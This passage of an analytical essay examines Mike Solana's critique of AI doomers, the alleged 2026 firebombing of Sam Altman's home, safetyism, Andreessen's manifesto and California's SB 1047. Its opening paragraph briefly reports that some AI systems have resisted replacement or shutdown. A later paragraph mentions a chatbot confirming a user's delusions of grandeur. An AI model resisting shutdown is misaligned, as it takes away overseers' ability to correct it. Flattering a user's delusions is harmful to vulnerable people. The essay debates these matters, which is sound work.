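A defender can reply that the theory did make predictions. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, long before anyone could test this on a capable AI. It would have been some evidence against him if models had never resisted replacement or shutdown. But "some systems will sometimes resist" is a much weaker prediction than "everyone will die", and the Mechanize founders can accept it without accepting that everyone will die.

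Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that engineers will get only one real attempt at controlling a superhuman AI. If they are right, the decisive test can't come early. A claim that can't be tested in advance may still be true, but the people who make it should be less sure of it. The Mechanize objection therefore seriously weakens Yudkowsky's case for near-certainty, but it matters much less to an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent. Someone can reach an estimate of that size simply by noticing that nobody has shown how to control such a machine.

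### Whether doomers believe what they say

Solana also doubts that the believers are sincere. He judges them by their revealed preferences, meaning what their actions show they believe or want, and sums up Yudkowsky's as "podcasts generally". He compares doomers to opponents of abortion, writing that he never really believed those who called abortion murder, except for the ones who planted pipe bombs at clinics, because anyone who truly thought a factory down the street was killing babies would do the same. He calls most doomers "incurably moderate" and concludes that they don't mean what they say.

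This argument works only if violence would help. In April 2026 Yudkowsky argued that it wouldn't. If a researcher about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later. If a company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to use. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die slightly later. He wrote that only a worldwide ban could work, and that only governments can impose one. He compared private violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, because desperation doesn't make either effective. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for treaties rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

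This succeeds as an answer to Solana, because someone can be certain of a catastrophe and still think a bomb wouldn't help. It is less satisfying as a case against violence, because a person who thinks alignment researchers need more time might value even a short delay. Several readers told Yudkowsky that he should have led with the point that murder is wrong. He does hold that view, and has long argued that people should not trust their own reasoning when it leads them to a terrible act for a good end.

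Revealed preference is a better argument against the heads of AI companies than against Yudkowsky. Altman and Amodei kept building AI after signing the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, though they may think that somebody worse would otherwise build it first.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Solana ended his argument by warning, "You're going to get someone killed." He worried about unstable people looking for a reason to act. He did not expect Yudkowsky to hurt anyone, and he granted that AI safety advocates had historically avoided calls for violence.

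At about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. According to FBI agent Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters about 80 minutes later, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document.

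The document listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. One part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". In another, the author wrote that since he was urging others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and prove his sincerity. Moreno-Gama had written about AI online for some time. On Discord, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and wrote "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. KRDO reports that he also talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

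California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack*, 2026). He also faces federal charges that carry up to 20 years in prison for the explosives and up to 10 for an unregistered weapon (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender blamed a mental health crisis and said he had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI (Associated Press, 2026). In June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing in July, his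 lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Safety groups condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI confirmed that Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, but said he had no role in the group. He had posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

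If the allegations are true, Solana's warning was a good one, because a man who feared extinction by AI tried to kill someone over it three years after Solana said this would happen. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, sounded much like him when she blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The attack is much weaker evidence about whose rhetoric was responsible. Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Musk said a year earlier that "we are summoning the demon", as Platformer recalled after the attack. In his published remark from that month, Solana criticised journalists for printing photographs of Altman's house.

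Some of the violence over AI has nothing to do with fears of extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers".

### Warning, lawmaking and incitement

Saying that AI may kill everyone is a prediction. Asking governments to ban AI and enforce the ban is a demand for state force, as most demands for a law are. Telling readers to kill an executive is incitement. Under the US Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish incitement only when the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Yudkowsky's TIME article contains a prediction and a demand for state force, while the document police found on Moreno-Gama urged people to kill.

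Solana worries more about consequences than law, and a lawful article can still push an unstable reader towards violence. Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders must tell their followers to stay peaceful, and says they do. He refuses to let "any madman" decide what a society may discuss. That is reasonable, because a rule against frightening predictions would also have silenced Teller. But Yudkowsky had told TIME's readers that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he could have added a sentence to that article ruling out private violence.

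Solana's comparison with abortion clinics could itself encourage violence, because it treats the bomber as the only sincere believer. That is very close to the standard of sincerity in the document police found. There is no sign that Moreno-Gama had read Solana, who was telling doomers to calm down. Others have been less careful. Yudkowsky complained in April 2026 that some supporters of faster AI development were taunting doomers, before and after the attack, for not turning violent.

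## The charge of hostility to progress, and Solana's own optimism

In April 2023, Solana warned that doomers would get someone killed, but he still described the most interesting of them as friendly to business and technology. By November he was calling them "decels". Above his essay on the OpenAI firing, he put a mock proverb, "it is not enough to be non-decel, we must be anti-decel", which parodies a line about racism usually credited to the activist Angela Davis.

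"Decel" is a favourite insult of effective accelerationism, an online movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. Whether it is fair depends on what the target wants to slow. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis, and Solana calls him a "thoughtful AI doomer". According to Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, Shear had said two months earlier that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. That makes him a decelerationist about AI, but hardly an enemy of technology. Solana's two descriptions are compatible as long as "decel" refers only to AI.

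### Opposing technology, slowing AI and "safetyism"

Someone who opposes technology in general would object to nuclear power and gene therapy as well as chatbots. Wanting to slow AI is a much narrower position, and many people who hold it are impatient for progress everywhere else. "Safetyism", a critics' term for treating safety as a value that overrides all others, describes how a person weighs risks, whatever the technology. Critics often conflate these accusations. Infonomena used "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and "effective altruists" for one "bizarre class of people", but conceded that the groups do not fully overlap and that many members would call themselves technology enthusiasts.

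The free-speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularized "safetyism" in their 2018 book about students, *The Coddling of the American Mind*. In *The Safety Police*, they define it as a culture in which safety has become a sacred value, so that people refuse trade-offs "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger". They also say that safety is good. The word has since spread beyond their definition. A columnist for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) complained that critics now use it against any attention to safety, including padded playgrounds and school crossing guards.

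*Against Safetyism*, an essay by the finance newsletter writer Byrne Hobart and the writer and tech founder Tobias Huber, applied the word "safetyism" to AI in April 2023. Pirate Wires published it with a note signed by Solana, who does not use the word in his main essays on AI. In the note, he grants that concern about AI is generally justified, but calls the philosophy of safetyism "perhaps, more dangerous than any of the field's most existential concerns".

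Hobart and Huber made a similar claim in their 2024 book, *Boom*. They write that the obsession with alignment could slow AI so much that it would "become an existential risk in itself" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). This is possible. If advanced AI would help people stop pandemics, for example, a delay would leave them exposed for longer. But a person who weighs the two dangers and thinks AI is the greater one can still prefer delay.

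Yudkowsky is not a safetyist in Haidt and Lukianoff's sense, because he would accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs, which is a trade-off, however alarming. His critics should say that he has the probabilities wrong. "Safetyist" better fits someone who demands proof that a system carries no risk, since no useful technology could pass that test.

### Solana's own view of AI

Solana wrote "Demonic" for Pirate Wires in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The title refers to a haunted-looking woman that the artist Supercomposite found by asking an image generator for the opposite of what she described. Solana was excited by the technology. He imagined training a model on his own writing and running a media company from his bedroom with "a couple dozen clones", and he wrote of the engineers' work, "There should be parades".

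His worry was about culture. He reasoned that a model could soon produce adequate work for a thousandth of what a person charges, so talented people would stay out of illustration or design. Later models would still have to learn from human work that was by then decades old. Output would grow enormously while the culture stopped changing, like the simulated world of *The Matrix*, which is stuck in 1999. He recommended going forward "with some caution".

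The argument relies on the doubtful claim that talented people will stop making new things once machines can do the routine work. Solana himself mentions that the camera broke the link between technical skill and the value of fine art, and painters became more inventive afterward. Commercial illustrators are in a worse position, because their clients may be content with adequate work.

In "Chaos", about four months later, Solana rejected both robot heaven and robot hell. He complained that science fiction examines one invention at a time and leaves out what else it would change. The intelligent machine is cruel in *Ex Machina* and kind in *Her*, but neither film explores its wider effects. The hero of *Her* still writes greeting cards for a living, although his AI could write millions of them for almost nothing.

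Solana expected machines to take over ordinary work quietly, and to apply somebody's judgements when they did it. An AI judge could only learn from earlier interpretations of the law. But Antonin Scalia and Ketanji Brown Jackson interpreted the US Constitution in incompatible ways, so a person would have to choose which rulings to train it on. Someone would make similar choices for AI teachers, doctors and content moderators. The result would be "the veneer of impartiality, but the rule of our programming kings". Because powerful models were so expensive, very few people would make these choices.

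This is the most substantial of Solana's worries, and it doesn't depend on AGI. Cheap models that anyone can download have weakened the premise about cost, although only rich organisations can train the strongest systems. Some of the people he fears share this worry. In February 2026, Fortune reported Amodei's warning that a small group of AI leaders, including himself, should not be in charge of the technology's future.

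Solana also faulted "techno optimists" for their "abject failure to produce a compelling vision" of life with advanced AI. He wrote that most companies in the field had not even named a business goal. He returned to this criticism in July 2025 in "Goonpocalypse", an essay about Ani, a flirtatious anime companion from Musk's xAI. ("Gooning" is slang for compulsive, drawn-out use of pornography.) He downloaded the app for what he called research and described Ani as "a therapist who doubles as a cam girl" (Pirate Wires, 2025). The essay's subtitle blames "the absence of a future vision" for paving "tech's road to hell" (Pirate Wires, 2025).

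He had voiced a related fear that May. TBPN Digest's *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein 'abundance' rebrand* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that he called most AI predictions noise but was alarmed to see a chatbot confirm a troubled user's delusions of grandeur. The summary describes this as his first genuine moment of concern about AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with the "great deal of risk" he claimed to be writing about in 2023.

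None of this has made him sympathetic to people who want to stop the industry from building. In August 2026 he mocked the movement against data centres in a post. Many of those campaigners object to noise, water use or electricity bills, and have no view about extinction. Some of their complaints have substance. Pirate Wires mapped the noise from America's 25 largest data centres and concluded that not all of those data centres annoy their neighbours and that the problem is "very solvable".

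### Where Solana parts from Marc Andreessen

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Techno-optimism is the view that technological growth is the main source of human progress and should be sped up. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies. He writes that slowing AI will lead to preventable deaths, and that allowing them is "a form of murder".

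Andreessen's charge depends on numbers he doesn't give. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.75 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen can reply that the chance is close to zero, or that a delay would not lower it, but he needs one of those claims to be true.

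Andreessen and Solana had the same opponents. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that Andreessen was posting furiously about the doomers during the OpenAI crisis. The two men differ mainly over risk. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error". Solana doubts that the catastrophe is coming but grants that building something nobody understands is dangerous.

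They also disagree about power. The manifesto presents markets as protection against monopolies, whereas Solana calls AI "a centralizing technology" and was troubled to see the industry cheering for Microsoft. They differ on art as well. In "Chaos", Solana recounts an exchange in which Andreessen predicted that AI would make everyone a better writer, and the investor Paul Graham answered that good writers don't use someone else's words. Solana thought the tools were inevitable but had not decided whether they would make him a worse writer.

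The manifesto partly answers Solana's complaint that optimists lack a vision. Andreessen describes abundant energy, falling prices and a population of 50 billion or more. However, he says little about what people would do all day alongside machines that could do their work, which is what Solana had asked about.

### What California's SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI systems without stopping their development. The bill therefore shows what many safety advocates wanted in practice.

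It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Friedman, in *California’s Controversial AI Bill*, noted in July 2024 that no existing model met the threshold. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest at the time, had used about half that much computing. In the version she described, developers had to:

- protect a model from theft and misuse;
- be able to shut it down fully;
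- choose tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

"Critical harm" meant disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

Sanjana Friedman wrote this critical account for Pirate Wires. She objected that developers would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, that their models posed no unreasonable risk, even though experts disagreed about what the risks were. She also disliked the new state agency the bill would create, whose unelected officials could advise the governor to declare an AI emergency. She referred readers to Solana's essay "Bugman vs. The Robots" for the quarrels within the tech industry.

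The objection about vagueness was reasonable. The one about perjury was weaker, because perjury requires knowingly lying, and an honest developer who misjudged a risk would not have done that. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among several points that opponents misstated. In August, legislators removed the perjury penalty and the new agency anyway. According to TheZvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, Anthropic had asked for many of the late amendments, which weakened the bill somewhat. Legislators also added a $10 million cost threshold for modified versions of covered models, as Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024) explains, so small companies that adapted someone else's model would rarely have to comply.

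### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors. On 19 July 2024, Brandon Gorrell reported in Pirate Wires that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which had launched that week with tools for testing and securing AI models. Gorrell argued that the bill would create demand for such tools, so Hendrycks might profit from a law his organisation had helped write.

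Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan had no plan to offer the audits, which, like an accounting firm's, would check whether a company had done what it promised. Gorrell answered that even an accounting firm would need test data, and that Gray Swan could sell the tools to collect it. Pirate Wires later corrected the article's claim that the new agency could choose the auditors.

Six days after the report, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill and would never be an auditing company. Hendrycks would give up his whole stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay as an unpaid adviser. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he became an adviser to Scale AI that November for $12 a year, without equity.

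The blogger Scott Alexander defended Hendrycks in Astral Codex Ten as incorruptible, and wrote that he had given away about $20 million in equity after "trolls" attacked him. Alexander then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.

Gorrell had found a real conflict of interest, and calling the critics trolls does not answer him. But Hendrycks removed the conflict within a week and kept supporting the bill, which is hard to explain if he wanted it for the money. Gorrell also left out that Founders Fund, which had invested in his own publication, Pirate Wires, reportedly owned shares in OpenAI, which the bill would have regulated.

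### The veto

Fortune (2024) reported that Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Musk also supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Alexander found this baffling, since most opponents had feared that the bill would burden small developers.

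Alexander also used the stock market to test the claim that the bill would devastate the industry. Prediction markets had put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33 per cent. If it would have cut the value of AI companies by 3 per cent, the veto should have raised their share prices by about 1 per cent. The four companies he checked, including the chip-maker Nvidia, rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Share prices often move by that much for no clear reason, so the test can't detect a modest cost, but the result is evidence against a devastating one.

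*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Solana had ended "Chaos" by asking "Who watches the watchmen?", and the bill was one answer. Someone who distrusts central power can reasonably reject that answer, because a state regulator is another centre of power.

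Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026 (dates from Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That is close to the transparency Solana requested from AI companies in 2023.

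### Making an exception for AI

Safety researchers answer the charge of hostility to progress by saying that a person can welcome most technology and still treat AI differently. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, supports them on this. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he calls the AI safety movement broadly "pro-science, techno-optimist, anti-stagnation" and a long-term friend of anyone who wants technological change.

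The exception isn't arbitrary, because its defenders base it on the risk of irreversible harm, a test that applies to other inventions too. That test would justify the same treatment for engineered viruses but not for driverless cars. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) likewise treats superintelligence as one case of a recurring problem, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

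A harder problem for this reply is that AI could speed up most other research. A long halt might delay new medicines as well as new chatbots, so a person who loves every technology except AI could still slow the rest. Some who favour strict controls acknowledge these stakes. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, discusses both superintelligence's promise for medicine and science and the power it would give whoever controlled it.

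Allies could also change the movement. Ball warned safety advocates against joining unions and activists who simply dislike AI, some of whom had backed SB 1047 without believing in catastrophic risk. Alexander was tempted by such an alliance because he thought the industry had ignored every concession. If safety groups form one, the charge that they oppose technology will be fairer than it was in 2023.

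Milder rules need not have this effect. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one, but regulation of nuclear power in the United States helped to make new reactors slow and expensive to build.

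Solana's best-known line on the subject is ambiguous. In November 2023 Solana wrote that if Altman was everything he claimed to be, the censorship at OpenAI would fade and "off will come the AI safety wheels". This is strictly a prediction about Altman, but the rest of the sentence, in which Yudkowsky "can scream at his god in the sky", suggests that Solana would enjoy seeing it come true.

Solana seems to have had censorship mainly in mind, but he doesn't separate filters on what a chatbot may say from tests of whether it can help someone build a weapon. A person can oppose the filters and still want the tests. If Solana wanted only the filters gone, most safety researchers would have no disagreement with him here, but if he wanted the tests gone as well, he would be removing a precaution against a danger that he says is real.

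OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company, Fortune reported in February 2026. The Trump administration, however, has since made plans to put the most advanced models through safety evaluations, after previously dismissing safety concerns, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Critics fear that officials will use the evaluations to block models they consider "woke", which would be the kind of censorship Solana objects to.
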